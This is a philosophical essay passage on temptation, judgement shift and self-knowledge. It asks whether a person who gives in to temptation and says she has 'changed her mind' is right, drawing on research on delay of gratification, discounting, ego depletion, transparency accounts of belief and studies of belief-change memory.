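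The psychologist Walter Mischel's "marshmallow tests" provide more evidence about attention. *Attention in Delay of Gratification* (Mischel and Ebbesen, 1970) reports how long preschool children waited for a preferred reward when they could see that reward, a less preferred one that they could have immediately, both, or neither. Mischel expected that seeing the preferred reward would help them wait. Holton recounts that children who could see it gave in much sooner than those who could not, and that seeing the lesser reward was just as harmful. The children who waited longest distracted themselves. Some covered their eyes, sang or played games with their hands and feet, and one took a nap. In later experiments, seeing the rewards did no harm if the researchers encouraged the children to think of them as somehow unreal.

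Holton thinks that seeing the treats weakens a child's resolve by making her reconsider. But sitting in front of a treat she cannot eat yet is also frustrating, and she may give up waiting to end the frustration while still believing that two cookies later would be better than one now. We cannot decide between these explanations from waiting times alone, but the times do show that how long children wait depends heavily on what they are looking at, even when the rewards are the same.

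A child may also stop waiting for a good reason. Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2012) connect children's waiting with their beliefs about whether the promised reward will come. If an adult has already broken one promise, a child has good reason to take the treat on the table. A child who doesn't know how long the wait will be may reasonably see ten minutes with no sign of the adult as evidence that it will be long. Such children have changed their minds in response to evidence, but waiting times alone don't distinguish them from children whose judgement the treat has distorted.

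Mischel's experiments became famous for a different claim, that children who wait longer do better later in life. Holton wrote in 2003 that strong self-control in these tests is "a very good predictor" of later academic and social success. Tyler Watts and his colleagues repeated the test with a newer sample and updated statistical methods. According to HCPLive's *Replication of Marshmallow Test Reveals Delayed Gratification May Be Less Predictive*, waiting predicted much less about later outcomes once they accounted for the children's socioeconomic status and environment. Watts cautioned that this does not make the ability to wait unimportant, but he thought teaching young children only to delay gratification was unlikely to make much difference. These results weaken the claim about later life but do not affect the findings about attention, which came from comparing the same task under different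 conditions.

### Preferences that reverse as the reward gets closer

A different research tradition explains lapses by the way people discount delayed rewards. In its commonest version, the present value *V* of a reward is

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

where *A* is the size of the reward, *D* is the delay until it arrives, and *k* measures how steeply the person discounts. The curve is a hyperbola. It falls very quickly over the first few units of delay and slowly after that.

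Suppose someone with a *k* of 1 per day can have either 50 units on a certain day or 100 units five days later. Ten days before the smaller reward, it is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the larger one is worth 100/16, or about 6.3, so she prefers to wait. On the day itself, the smaller reward is worth 50 and the larger one is worth 100/6, or about 16.7, so she prefers the smaller one. The two values are equal when 50/(1 + *d*) = 100/(6 + *d*), where *d* is the number of days until the smaller reward. This gives *d* = 4, so her ranking reverses four days before the smaller reward.

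Exponential discounting, which is standard in economics, reduces a reward's value by the same percentage for each day of delay. The table compares the two, using a rate of 10 per cent a day for the exponential columns.

| Days before the smaller reward | 50 units, hyperbolic | 100 units, hyperbolic | 50 units, exponential | 100 units, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 17.4 | 20.6 |
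| 4 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 32.8 | 38.7 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 14.3 | 45.0 | 53.1 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 16.7 | 50.0 | 59.0 |

In the exponential columns the larger reward is always worth about 1.18 times as much as the smaller one. If each day of delay multiplies value by *δ*, the two values are 50*δ*^*d* and 100*δ*^(*d* + 5), and the ratio of the second to the first is 2*δ*^5. Because *d* has dropped out, the ratio does not change as the day approaches. A more impatient person, with a *δ* of 0.8, would prefer the smaller reward, but she would have preferred it all along. (Exponential curves can cross if the person discounts the two goods at different rates, for example wine more steeply than clear mornings.)

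The hyperbolic model reproduces an important part of Nadia's history: at breakfast she prefers a clear head, and at nine she prefers the glass, although she has learned nothing new. But a change in preference doesn't have to be a change in judgement. As Nora Heinzelmann explains on The Brains Blog, the economic framework behind these models assumes that people choose what they prefer and prefer what has most value for them. It therefore cannot describe someone who chooses dessert while valuing a good night's sleep more. The model's curve would fit Nadia's choices equally well if, like Sam, she were drinking against her judgement.

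Animal behaviour gives another reason to distinguish a change of preference from a change of judgement. Neil Levy's *Resisting 'Weakness of the Will'* (2011) describes pigeons that take a small reward when it is available, but can learn to peck a button beforehand that removes this option and makes them wait for a larger one. Levy says that animals, like people, judge one way in advance and another way when the reward is at hand. It is more cautious to say that the pigeon's preference reverses, because we can explain its behaviour without supposing that it has an opinion about which reward it ought to take. A person can also have an opinion about her own reversed preference, and may well think it silly.

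The model also implies that temptation can change a person's preference about the present choice without changing her preference about later ones. Suppose that the person in the example faces the same choice again in a week. On the day she takes the first 50 units, the next 50 are seven days away and worth 6.3 to her, while the next 100 are twelve days away and worth 7.7. So even as she gives in, she prefers to wait next time. George Ainslie, who did much to develop this approach, thinks that judgement shifts in the same limited way. As Levy reports his view, people go from judging that they ought to refrain to judging that they ought to refrain on every occasion except this one. If that is right, at nine on Thursday Nadia still thinks that she should not drink on other evenings before work, and she is wrong if she mistakes her exception for tonight for a new view about all such evenings.

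The economist George Loewenstein's work on "hot" states, such as hunger, craving, anger and pain, and "cold" states suggests a wider effect. He argues that people in a cold state underestimate how much a hot one will change what they want, and that people in a hot state fail to see how much of what they want is due to it. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. Those who were hungry when they chose picked unhealthy snacks more often, although their hunger then had no bearing on what they would want in a week. If Nadia extends her present state into the future like this, she might at nine sincerely plan to drink next Thursday as well. She would then have stronger grounds for thinking she had changed her mind, but she could still be wrong, because the plan may not last until morning.

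Discounting also fails to explain some of the lapses in Mischel's experiments. A child who decides to wait but gives in after several minutes was willing to wait when the larger reward was further away, so on the simple discounting model she should be even more willing as it gets closer. Heinzelmann notes that researchers have proposed more complex models of such cases that allow for uncertainty or sudden visceral impulses. Karniol and Miller's results suggest another explanation, that the child comes to think less of the larger reward during the wait.

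### Tired judgement

In a 2011 paper, Levy defends a more detailed account of how judgement shifts, based on experiments about "ego depletion", the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource. In a typical experiment, one group does a task that requires self-control, such as watching a funny film without smiling, and another does an equally effortful task that does not. Both groups then try something that demands persistence, such as keeping a hand in icy water or working on an anagram they don't know is unsolvable. In the early studies, the first group gave up sooner. Levy also cites experiments in which dieters ate more ice cream or biscuits after a task that required self-control. Since dieters have resolved to eat less, he concludes that depletion produces weakness of will.

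Holton had used the same research to argue that willpower is a separate faculty. He compared it to a muscle, which takes effort to use, tires in the short run and grows stronger with exercise. People who had made themselves eat radishes when chocolates were available spent less time on difficult puzzles afterwards. Holton thought it more likely that both tasks draw on a single capacity for sticking to resolutions than that eating radishes weakens a person's intention to solve puzzles.

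Levy accepted these findings but thought the effects were too broad for a faculty with that one function. According to the studies he cites, depletion lowers people's scores on intelligence tests and makes them less willing to help others, and making a series of choices can cause it even when there is no temptation to resist. He concluded that depletion switches people from slow, effortful reasoning to quick, automatic thinking. Weakness of will would then be one result of this general change, and there would be no need for a special faculty of willpower. Holton objected that some people are better at self-control than at other kinds of effortful reasoning, and others are worse, which would be surprising if both depended on the same general capacity.

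Levy used two experiments to argue that depletion changes judgement and not just the strength of desire. In one, people chose a film to watch a few days later, and depleted people chose fewer highbrow films. Levy reasons that a desire is strongest when its object is within reach, so it could hardly have overpowered them days in advance, and they must have judged the lighter film the better choice. In the other, people heard arguments against their own opinions. Strong arguments persuaded depleted and rested people equally, but weak arguments persuaded the depleted people more.

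He used this to explain how temptation alters judgement. A tempted person has an argument for giving in, if only that the wine would be pleasant, and remembers others from previous occasions. Thinking of replies takes effort. A tired person does not make the effort, so she accepts a poor argument and comes to judge that she should give in.

The inference from the film choices depends on how broadly people's judgement shifts. Levy admits that the limited shift Ainslie describes, in which people make an exception only for the present occasion, seems common. He also concedes that if shifts were typically that narrow, the behavioural evidence would not favour his own account over one in which desire overpowers an unchanged judgement.

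Much of the experimental evidence for Levy's account has since weakened. In 2016 Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues published a preregistered replication, with methods and analysis fixed before they collected any data. They found a depletion effect close to zero across 23 laboratories and more than 2,000 participants. In 2021 Kathleen Vohs, who had run some of the early studies with dieters, and many colleagues also found little or no effect in a preregistered test of about 3,500 participants in 36 laboratories. Levy says on The Brains Blog that he is no longer confident in the depletion account because crucial experiments failed to replicate.

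This also weakens Holton's argument, because he and Levy were interpreting the same experiments. Without those experiments, neither has good experimental grounds for saying whether willpower is a separate faculty. The claim that temptation shifts judgement is better supported, since Karniol and Miller's results do not depend on depletion. But the most direct evidence that the shift extends to people's verdicts about what to do came from the experiments on film choices and weak arguments, and both relied on depleting people first.

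Levy still believes in judgement shift, but now suggests a different mechanism. It is based on the theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its prediction errors. A cue that a drug is available is an unexpectedly good sign to an addict, and it conflicts with her brain's model of a world in which she does not take the drug. Her brain can remove the conflict by revising the model, so that she comes to judge that she ought to take the drug, perhaps because the day has been especially trying. Levy thinks a weaker form of this process may explain ordinary temptation. He calls this idea "doubly speculative", because the evidence does not settle the account even for addiction. He also doubts that any single mechanism explains every lapse, and suspects that people are often wrong about what they judge best.

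Levy's earlier paper also distinguishes a judgement shift from a change of mind. A shift is brief and the person typically regrets what she did, whereas a change of mind lasts and typically results from deliberation. At nine o'clock Nadia cannot yet tell whether her new judgement will last or whether she will regret acting on it. She could only check whether she had deliberated, and if Levy's mechanism is even roughly right, that check would mislead her. She has just considered some arguments for having a glass and found them convincing. She doesn't notice that they are weak or that she did not look for replies, so it would feel to her much like deliberation.

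### Breaking a decision without revising it

Schwenkler argues that Holton and Bratman have overlooked a common way of giving in to temptation, in which the person never revises her decision. In his main example, he is in his office and has decided to finish a section of a paper before he teaches at noon. He answers a few emails, goes out for coffee, reads a chapter of a new book, reformats his bibliography and stares at his bookshelf. By the time he has to get ready for class, he has written one paragraph and a footnote. He never decides to do something other than write. Thoughts such as "it's only a short break" and "it's just a way to clear your head" tempt him by making each activity seem compatible with his decision.

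He calls this "temptation to violation" and contrasts it with "temptation to indecision", in which the person is drawn to revise the decision, as he would have done if he had given up on writing to watch a World Cup match. He thinks people can violate a decision without revising it because decisions rarely specify exactly which actions would carry them out. A morning's writing may include some coffee and staring at the shelf. Nobody can say in advance how much is too much, so each further break can seem to fall within the limit. A person gives in to temptation, though, only if they act from a desire not to write or to do something else. Someone who hated marking but spent the morning on it because he mistakenly thought it was urgent would not have given in to temptation, even though he failed to write.

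Schwenkler believes all morning that he should finish the section, so his judgement about the matter he has decided does not shift. Getting coffee is not akrasia as Davidson defines it either, because he does not think, as he gets it, that he should not be getting it. He allows that temptation may corrupt a different judgement, about which activities are compatible with the decision. Someone could defend a version of Holton's claim by counting this as a shift, but that version would be much weaker, since the person would still hold the settled judgement and readily affirm it.

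Schwenkler agrees that such a person has sometimes secretly abandoned his decision, or never made it, and is deceiving himself about what he intends, but denies that this is always so. The man in the office may have outlined the section over breakfast, cancelled appointments and closed his door. He may have caught himself wasting time and gone back to work, and despaired at noon over how little he had done. People who behave like this usually do intend to write.

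Schwenkler gives another example that is very close to Nadia's. Someone who has decided not to drink on weekday evenings tells himself that he has to calm his nerves after an awful day with the children, and that he isn't "really" drinking if he has only a small glass. Nadia could drink on Thursday in the same frame of mind, still holding her settled judgement and not believing that she has given it up. This would be harder if she had explicitly decided to have no alcohol before work, because a small glass plainly breaks that rule and she would have to revise the decision or knowingly defy it. In the kitchen she says that she has changed her mind, which is some evidence that she is not treating the glass as an exception, because she would have no reason to say this if she thought that the glass did not count.

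## How an agent knows what it has settled

When Nadia says "I have changed my mind", she is reporting on herself, and people normally take such reports on trust. If she said she believed the corner shop closed at ten, nobody would ask how she knew that she believed it. Her report on Thursday evening is more open to error, because it concerns a judgement that she formed over two years and relies on from week to week, while the verdict most vivid in her mind is one she reached a minute ago about a glass of wine.

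### Verdicts and standing beliefs

Philosophers distinguish an occurrent judgement, which is an event, from a standing or "dispositional" belief, which is a lasting condition. Someone who looks out of the window and concludes that it is raining makes an occurrent judgement. Her belief that Copenhagen is the capital of Denmark is a standing one, which she keeps even while she sleeps. Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, gives two rough sufficient conditions for a standing belief. A person has one if she has endorsed a claim, stored it in memory and can readily recall it, or if the claim guides her in the right way. For example, if a man avoids spilling salt whenever he wants to avoid bad luck, and takes fright when he thinks he has spilled some, he believes that spilling salt is unlucky.

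A settled judgement is a standing belief. Nadia's settled judgement meets both of Gertler's conditions, since she can recall it at any time and it has kept her from drinking many evenings in a row. Her judgement at nine o'clock that a glass is fine is an occurrent one.

We usually come to believe something by judging that it is so, but the philosopher Christopher Peacocke describes a case in which the belief does not follow. An academic judges, for excellent reasons, that degrees from other countries are as good as degrees from her own. Yet her hiring decisions make it clear that she does not really believe this. She would be mistaken if she said that she used to look down on foreign degrees but had changed her mind. As in Nadia's case, a sincere judgement leaves a standing belief unchanged, although most of us would side with the academic's new judgement and with Nadia's old belief.

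*How to make up your mind* (Ziff 2024) retells a similar example from Schwitzgebel, who describes in-between cases that are neither clearly belief nor clearly its absence. Daniel, a PhD student, sincerely says that low-wage workers deserve as much respect as well-paid people. He votes accordingly and argues for it well. But he talks down to the workers he meets, and his unguarded thoughts favour the well-dressed. Schwitzgebel doubts that Daniel believes what he says. Ziff prefers to say that Daniel has a special sort of belief, a "committed belief". A committed belief is one that a person treats as true in conscious reasoning, sincerely endorses on reflection, and can then support with reasons, however thin. These conditions must hold for more than a fleeting period, and they must be ones the person would still have met if things had gone slightly differently.

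Before Thursday, Nadia's endorsement and her habits agree, so on either view she believes that she should not drink before work. At nine on Thursday she stops endorsing that judgement for an hour, which is a much smaller division than Daniel's lifelong one.

### What a real change involves

A settled judgement lasts, so one contrary verdict is not enough to replace it. The philosopher Annette Baier described a change of mind as second thoughts that revise an earlier judgement to correct its faults. Woodard (2025) adopts this description in *The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing*, along with Daniel Dennett's remark that people can lose an opinion without discarding it. Someone who forgets what she thought, or who thinks differently after a bump on the head, has not changed her mind.

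Baier also pointed out that a person must have made up her mind before she can change it. Woodard illustrates this with the writer Ian Leslie, who believed he had opposed a decision until a friend changed his mind. On reflection, Leslie realised that he had never opposed the decision, and had only disliked a story about it and the people telling the story. So a person can sincerely report a change of mind that did not happen. Nadia's mistake is different, because she is right about what she thought before but wrong about what she thinks now.

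If a change of mind replaces one settled judgement with another, we should expect it to persist after the temptation has gone. A verdict that depends on an open bottle should disappear soon after someone corks it. A short-lived view can still pass this test. Nadia's view based on her doctor's first letter lasted only a day, but it would have survived if someone had removed every bottle from the house.

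Nadia should also be able to name a reason for her new judgement. Shields, in *On the value of changing your mind*, uses "change of mind" only for changes that respond to evidence. Ordinary usage is looser, and Woodard quotes Simone Weil's observation that passion, fancy and fatigue also influence our ideas. If Nadia discovers that late nights caused her bad mornings, she can say what her old judgement got wrong. If she says only that the wine would be pleasant, she is repeating something she already knew when she settled the question.

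A real change of mind should also change the many thoughts and plans connected to the old judgement. If Nadia has given up her settled judgement, she should come to think that her bad mornings had some other cause, or that they mattered less than she supposed. She should see that she had no need to refuse her colleague's invitation on Tuesday, and she might buy wine for next week. If she thinks none of this, and still intends to turn down the next invitation, the new verdict has not replaced the old one in guiding what she thinks and plans. Peacocke's academic fails this test, since her opinion of foreign degrees never affects her hiring decisions.

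These marks do not define a change of mind, because any one of them can be present without a change or absent when there is one. A bump on the head might permanently alter a person's opinions in every part of her life, though she could give no reason for her new opinions. Someone else may revise a judgement for an excellent reason but take months to adjust her habits. People also forget their reasons, and few of us can say how we learned that Copenhagen is the capital of Denmark. But when all three marks are present the change is clearly real, and when all three are missing the person has undergone only a shift. It is a further question whether Nadia could use them at nine to check herself, since persistence and spread can mostly be seen only afterwards.

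### Is there a fact at nine o'clock?

Persistence is better treated as a disposition. If it depended on what Nadia actually thought on Friday, and she fell asleep at ten on Thursday and never woke up, we would have to say that she had neither changed her mind nor kept it. A cup on a shelf is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it. Similarly, it may be true at nine that Nadia would return to her old view if the telephone rang and she had to leave the kitchen for half an hour. Ziff's requirement that a committed belief should hold in slightly different circumstances also makes commitment a disposition. What Nadia thinks on Friday morning is then evidence of a fact that already existed on Thursday.

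There is not always a fact about what an agent has settled, as Schwitzgebel's in-between cases suggest. If Nadia had drunk a glass on several Thursdays that autumn and felt less bothered each time, whether she would return to her old view might depend on who telephoned and what they talked about.

Her remark may also help bring about the judgement it describes. She might tell the visitor that she has changed her mind, buy a case of wine because of it, and accept an invitation for Tuesday because she would feel foolish refusing. By the end of the month she may well have a new settled judgement. But her remark would still have been false when she made it, just as a man who wrongly thinks he has a cold is still wrong if he catches one next week.

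### Changing one's mind without new evidence

A reason for changing a judgement need not be new evidence. People sometimes go over the same evidence again and rightly reach a different conclusion. In *A Puzzle About Fickleness*, Woodard asks why doing this once seems admirable but doing it constantly seems irrational.

Woodard's examples are two amateur historians interested in how the American pilot Amelia Earhart died. Both think she most likely died in a plane crash or in Japanese captivity. Tom believes she died in a crash until the middle of June, then reassesses the evidence and believes for the rest of the month that she died in captivity. Fran believes it was a crash on 1 June, captivity on 2 June, a crash again on 3 June, and so on. Neither of them gains or loses any evidence. Both know how often they have changed their minds, and both reason their way to each change. (Woodard separates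 this from "jumping", in which someone flips between opinions without reasoning.) Each of Fran's changes looks just like Tom's, yet something seems wrong with her and not with him.

Woodard attributes the difference to Fran's history, which gives her evidence that Tom lacks. After enough reversals, Fran has good reason to expect another and to conclude that she is unreliable about how Earhart died. This is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well she reasons about the question, not about the question itself. Tom has reversed himself only once, and nobody would call a person unreliable about basketball because she got one of two trivia questions wrong. Woodard concludes that Fran should suspend judgement, but allows that repeated changes can be reasonable if the evidence is complicated and the person has grounds to think that she improves each time.

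Fran's fault goes beyond the inconvenience of changing her mind. Woodard imagines Anya, who receives $100 every time she genuinely changes her mind about some theoretical question. Being fickle would make Anya money, but she would still be in a poor position to know the answer. In another example, Nat has often wavered over whether God exists. He knows that if he comes to believe it, he will join a monastery, where he will have strong practical incentives to keep believing it. Those incentives would make his belief last without making him any more reliable about God. Likewise, if Nadia stuck to her new verdict because she had bought a case of wine, that would be poor evidence that she had corrected a mistake.

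Woodard also proposes a "Ratifiability Norm", on which you should not believe something now if you expect to stop believing it without gaining or losing evidence about it. At nine on Thursday this norm would count against Nadia's new verdict, provided she remembers how previous evenings ended. But taken literally, it would also count against her settled judgement, because on Wednesday she may well expect to think differently the next evening without having learned anything new about wine. It would be strange if knowing how an open bottle affects her obliged her to suspend judgement the day before. The natural remedy is to apply the norm only to changes she expects to result from reassessing the evidence, since those are the changes Woodard has in mind. We would then need to know whether Nadia reassesses her evidence on Thursday or simply finds herself with a different verdict. Woodard admits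 that this can be hard to tell in practice, because people can redeliberate without being conscious of it.

### Looking outward to learn what one believes

Nadia's mistake is easier to understand if we consider how people ordinarily find out what they believe. Gareth Evans observed that someone who wants to know whether he thinks there will be a third world war doesn't search his mind for the belief. He considers the state of the world, exactly as he would if the question were whether there will be a war. Philosophers call this the transparency method, because he looks through his belief to what it is about. If Nadia used it, she would go through the following steps:

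1. She asks herself, "Do I believe that I should not drink before work?"
2. She replaces this with the question, "Should I not drink before work?"
3. She considers the wine, the mornings and her job, and reaches an answer.
4. She reports that answer as what she believes.

Alex Byrne condensed the method into a rule, which Gertler discusses: "If p, believe that you believe that p." A person can apply the rule only to what she takes to be true, and she believes whatever she takes to be true. The rule therefore gives her the right answer, although it looks like a bad inference because nobody has thought of most truths. It works even when she is wrong about the world. If she mistakes a garden sprinkler for rain, she is still right that she believes it is raining. According to *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020), a discussion of Byrne's later book, he extends this approach to perception, desire, intention,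 emotion, memory and other states, and in each case the person infers her own state from a premise about the world.

Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), bases the method on responsibility. In a passage Gertler quotes, he says that being aware of one's belief is being aware of one's commitment to its truth. When I ask what I believe about something, it is up to me to answer by judging the matter. If I could find out only by studying my own behaviour, as a biographer might, I would be estranged from my own opinion.

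Gertler objects that a person who uses the method learns what she judges when she has finished, not what she already believed when she began. In the third step she makes a judgement that she may never have made before. Gertler compares Byrne's rule with a rule for finding out whether your toes are wiggling. You try to wiggle them, and if you succeed, you believe that they are wiggling. Your belief will be true, but this would be a poor way to learn whether they were wiggling a moment ago.

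A person could try to avoid this by using only evidence she already has. Few people have considered whether there are bicycles on the moon, but most can answer at once from what they know about the moon and astronauts. Their answer shows what they were already disposed to think. Gertler says that someone who does this is no longer looking outward. She is like a diner asked whether she can recognise, in a mirror, the person at the table behind her. If the diner turned round to look, she would no longer be answering the question.

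Even this precaution can fail. Gertler's Nick grew up believing that spilling salt brings bad luck. He now knows this is superstition, but when he spills salt he still feels a sense of doom and throws a pinch over his shoulder. When he considers whether salt is dangerous, he concludes that it is not, and he fails to find the belief that makes him throw it. Lucy has long believed that she will marry her partner, Schroeder, and her evidence as a whole supports this. When someone asks about their future on a day when she is worried about money, his poor prospects come to mind, and she answers that she doubts they will ever marry.

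Gertler based Lucy's case on research by Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft, who asked people to think about the reasons for their feelings towards their partners. People tended to give reasons that were plausible, easy to think of and easy to put into words. Those reasons were not always the causes of the feelings, and people often changed their attitudes to fit the reasons they had given. If Lucy did the same, her answer could cause the change she was reporting.

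Lucy's case is the closest to Nadia's. Nadia has no new evidence to exclude, so confining herself to what she already knows would not help. The open bottle affects which parts of her evidence come to mind and how much weight she gives them. She asks whether she should drink, gets tonight's answer, and reports it as her settled view. She also remembers thinking differently at breakfast, so she infers that she has changed her mind since. Her accurate memory helps to produce the mistake, because if she had forgotten what she thought at breakfast, she would have no change to report.

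The question she is answering may change at the same time. In front of an open bottle, "Should I drink before work?" easily becomes "Should I have this glass?" Her answer to the second question is at most a one-evening exception of the kind Ainslie describes, but she reports it as her answer to the first.

### What defenders of the method can say

One reply is that Gertler's examples don't involve beliefs. The philosopher Tamar Gendler uses the word "alief" for an automatic attitude like Nick's, which moves a person without being their opinion about what is true. On this view, the method did not miss any of Nick's beliefs. Gertler answers that his attitude combines with his desires to guide his actions, as beliefs do. Byrne suggests that Nick also believes that salt is harmless. Gertler is willing to grant this, but then Nick would have two contradictory beliefs, and the method finds only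 one of them.

In any case, calling the older attitude an alief does not help with Nadia. Nick throws salt against his better judgement, but Nadia's settled view is her better judgement, which she reached by thinking carefully. If either of her attitudes is a mere reaction to what is in front of her, it is the new one.

Ziff's account suggests a more interesting reply. He regards a committed belief as something a person keeps doing, by endorsing the same claim over time, rather than as an item in memory that she might look up correctly or incorrectly. Whenever she reflects on the claim, she evaluates it again and renews or revises her commitment, though she may carry a belief forward from an earlier reflection without repeating all the work. On this account, the fact that the method makes people judge afresh is no objection to it, since that is how they maintain such beliefs.

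This describes a good deal of reflection accurately, but it seems to prove too much. If each reflection renews or revises the commitment, then Nadia revises hers at nine and is right to say so. Ziff's definition prevents this, because a committed belief must last more than fleetingly and hold in slightly different circumstances, and a single endorsement in front of a bottle does not meet that condition. So a defender can say that we make up our minds by looking outward, but she should not add that looking outward once is enough to show what we have concluded. Quassim Cassam raises a related doubt in *Knowing What You Believe*, arguing that the transparency account fails to explain how people could know their own beliefs immediately, without relying on observation, evidence or inference. If a person can judge something without coming to believe it, as Cassam and Peacocke both hold, then going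 from "this is so" to "I believe this" is a further step, and she can get it wrong.

Byrne's more modest defence is that trying to follow his rule *usually* produces knowledge. Gertler replies that beliefs often survive the discovery that the evidence is against them, and that nobody has shown how often current evidence and standing belief agree. Byrne may well be right about most questions. Nadia's momentary judgement about where she keeps the corkscrew never differs from her settled one, and the same is true of thousands of her other beliefs. But because the method almost always works, she gets little practice in noticing when it fails, and it feels no different to her when temptation makes it fail.

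### The gambler's resolution

Someone can remember what he settled and yet find that it does not bind him. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre describes a man who has sincerely resolved to give up gambling. As he approaches the gaming table, he remembers the resolution he had counted on to hold him back, but finds that it is only something he once did and cannot stop him from playing. If he wants it to bind him, he must make it again, and he is as free not to as he was the first time. Sartre calls this experience anguish about the past.

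Moran reads the case as a conflict between two ways a person can regard his own resolution. As someone deciding what to do, the gambler regards it as his answer to the question whether to play, and that question is closed while he stands by it. He can also regard it as an observer would, as a psychological fact about him that has a certain strength, and his history then gives him reason to wonder how long it will last. Moran thinks the gambler looks to this fact for a reassurance it cannot give, since how firm the resolution is depends on whether he stands by it. But Moran doesn't think the gambler should ignore the observer's view, because a man who declared himself cured and took no interest in his record would also be evading something.

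Moran's reading fits what happens when Nadia asks herself what she believes. She considers the wine and the mornings, but not the fact that she has thought for two years that she should not drink. If she recalls that fact at all, it seems to her a biographical fact, with no more authority than a fact about what her sister thinks. But tonight's verdict seems to her the plain truth about the glass. So it is natural for her to call the older judgement "what I used to think" and tonight's verdict "what I think".

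Nadia's judgement should be easier to return to than a resolution, because it rests on evidence. According to Sartre, the gambler has to make his resolution again from nothing. Nadia has two years of mornings to consider, and they are as good evidence at nine as they were at breakfast. She may still find that evidence unimpressive, as the children in Karniol and Miller's study came to think less of the reward they were waiting for. But she would at least be considering what supports her judgement instead of asking how strong it feels.

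She could also look inward, as Gertler recommends for Nick. If Nick pictures salt falling from a shaker and notices a sense of foreboding, he may conclude that he still believes in the superstition. Gertler cites suggestive evidence from one study that people can detect motives they are unaware of by vividly imagining a situation and noticing how it would make them feel. Nadia might imagine her colleague inviting her for a drink next Tuesday and notice whether she expects to decline. If she does, she has probably not changed her mind. But the exercise could mislead her, because she would be imagining Tuesday while wanting a drink on Thursday. In Read and van Leeuwen's study, hungry office workers chose their snacks for the following week as if they would still be hungry.

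### Remembering what one used to think

Nadia remembers her earlier opinion correctly, but experiments suggest that people whose opinions have changed often do not. In 1970 the psychologists Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell asked students how much control students should have over the courses their university offered. In a later session, the students wrote essays against their own position. Some then stated their present opinion, while others tried to recall the one they had given before. The essays shifted the students' opinions, but those who tried to recall their earlier opinion reported one much like the new one and did not notice that it had changed.

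In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) describe a similar experiment that George Goethals and Richard Reckman published in 1973. High-school students first gave their opinions on busing pupils to integrate schools racially. Each then joined a small discussion among students who shared their opinion, where a confederate of the researchers argued forcefully for the other side. The students tended to move towards the confederate's position. When they tried to recall their original opinions, they reported views closer to their new opinions than to the ones they had first given.

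Wolfe and Williams looked for the same effect in factual beliefs. They asked undergraduates, on a nine-point scale, whether they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, and invited back those who answered near either end. In the first experiment, 128 returned after seven to eleven weeks, and in the second, 117 returned after six to ten weeks. Each read a one-sided account of the research, about 1,900 words long, that either supported or opposed their original opinion. They then stated their current belief and tried to recall the answer they had given at the start of term. In the table, 1 is the strongest form of a person's original opinion, 5 is unsure and 9 is the strongest form of the opposite opinion.

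| Experiment and text | Original belief | Belief after reading | Recalled original belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, disagreeing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| First, agreeing text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Second, disagreeing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Second, agreeing text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In both experiments, the opinions of people who had read a disagreeing text shifted by nearly 1.8 points, and their recollection of their original opinions shifted about three-quarters as far. How well they had understood or remembered the text made no detectable difference. Part of the shift would have happened anyway, because the researchers had selected people with extreme answers, and such people tend to answer less extremely the second time. That probably explains some of the drift among those who read an agreeing text. But the researchers assigned the texts at random, so the difference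 between the groups is good evidence that the disagreeing texts changed both what people believed and what they thought they had believed.

It is less certain that these beliefs were settled. Wolfe and Williams chose spanking as the subject because most undergraduates have no children and little commitment to a view about it. They acknowledge that some participants may have formed an opinion only when they took the first survey. The average reader of a text that opposed their view stayed on the original side of the midpoint, so most of the change was a loss of confidence rather than a reversal. Someone who has had two years of bad mornings might remember her earlier view much better.

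The psychologist Michael Ross suggested that people make such errors because they reconstruct their past attitudes, starting from what they think now and applying a theory about whether they are likely to have changed. If they assume that they are consistent, they conclude that they have always thought as they do now. The participants had changed without realising it. Nadia makes the opposite mistake, because she believes that she has changed when she has not. If she were like the participants, she would pour the wine and say that she had never minded drinking on weekday evenings. But Ross's theory also allows for errors in Nadia's direction, since people may assume that they have changed and exaggerate the difference.

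Some studies of "attitude polarization" come closer to her error. People read arguments on both sides of a controversial issue and then say whether their attitudes have changed. Many report that their attitudes have become more extreme. But according to Wolfe and Williams, researchers who compare ratings from before and after the reading tend not to find such a change. So it seems that people sometimes sincerely report a change in their attitude that has not occurred.

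These experiments show that people trying to recall their earlier views rely heavily on their current ones. They did not measure how often someone in Nadia's position mistakes a momentary judgement for a new settled view. No one in them was resisting a temptation, and the readers of the spanking texts had to remember back over weeks, whereas Nadia has to remember only that morning. Those readers also received arguments and data, so by the marks above some of them may have changed their minds in the full sense, although nobody tested later whether their new beliefs lasted.

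Studies of "choice blindness" trick people about what they chose. In the original experiment, which *Restoring sight in choice blindness* summarises, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. They reported the swap in only 13 per cent of those trials, and otherwise usually explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, applied the method to moral opinions. People filled in a paper survey rigged to reverse the meaning of two of their answers, and the researchers then asked them to discuss those answers. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one reversal, and many argued clearly and coherently for a view they had just denied.

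The requirement is that a change of mind should answer to a reason the person can name. But Hall's participants could name reasons for opinions they had never expressed before, so if Nadia gives a reason for her new verdict, that does not show that the reason produced it. A better test is whether she would return to her old view if the reason turned out to be false. If she says she wants the glass because she has discovered that she sleeps well after wine, and still wants it when someone shows her that she doesn't, her verdict did not depend on the discovery.

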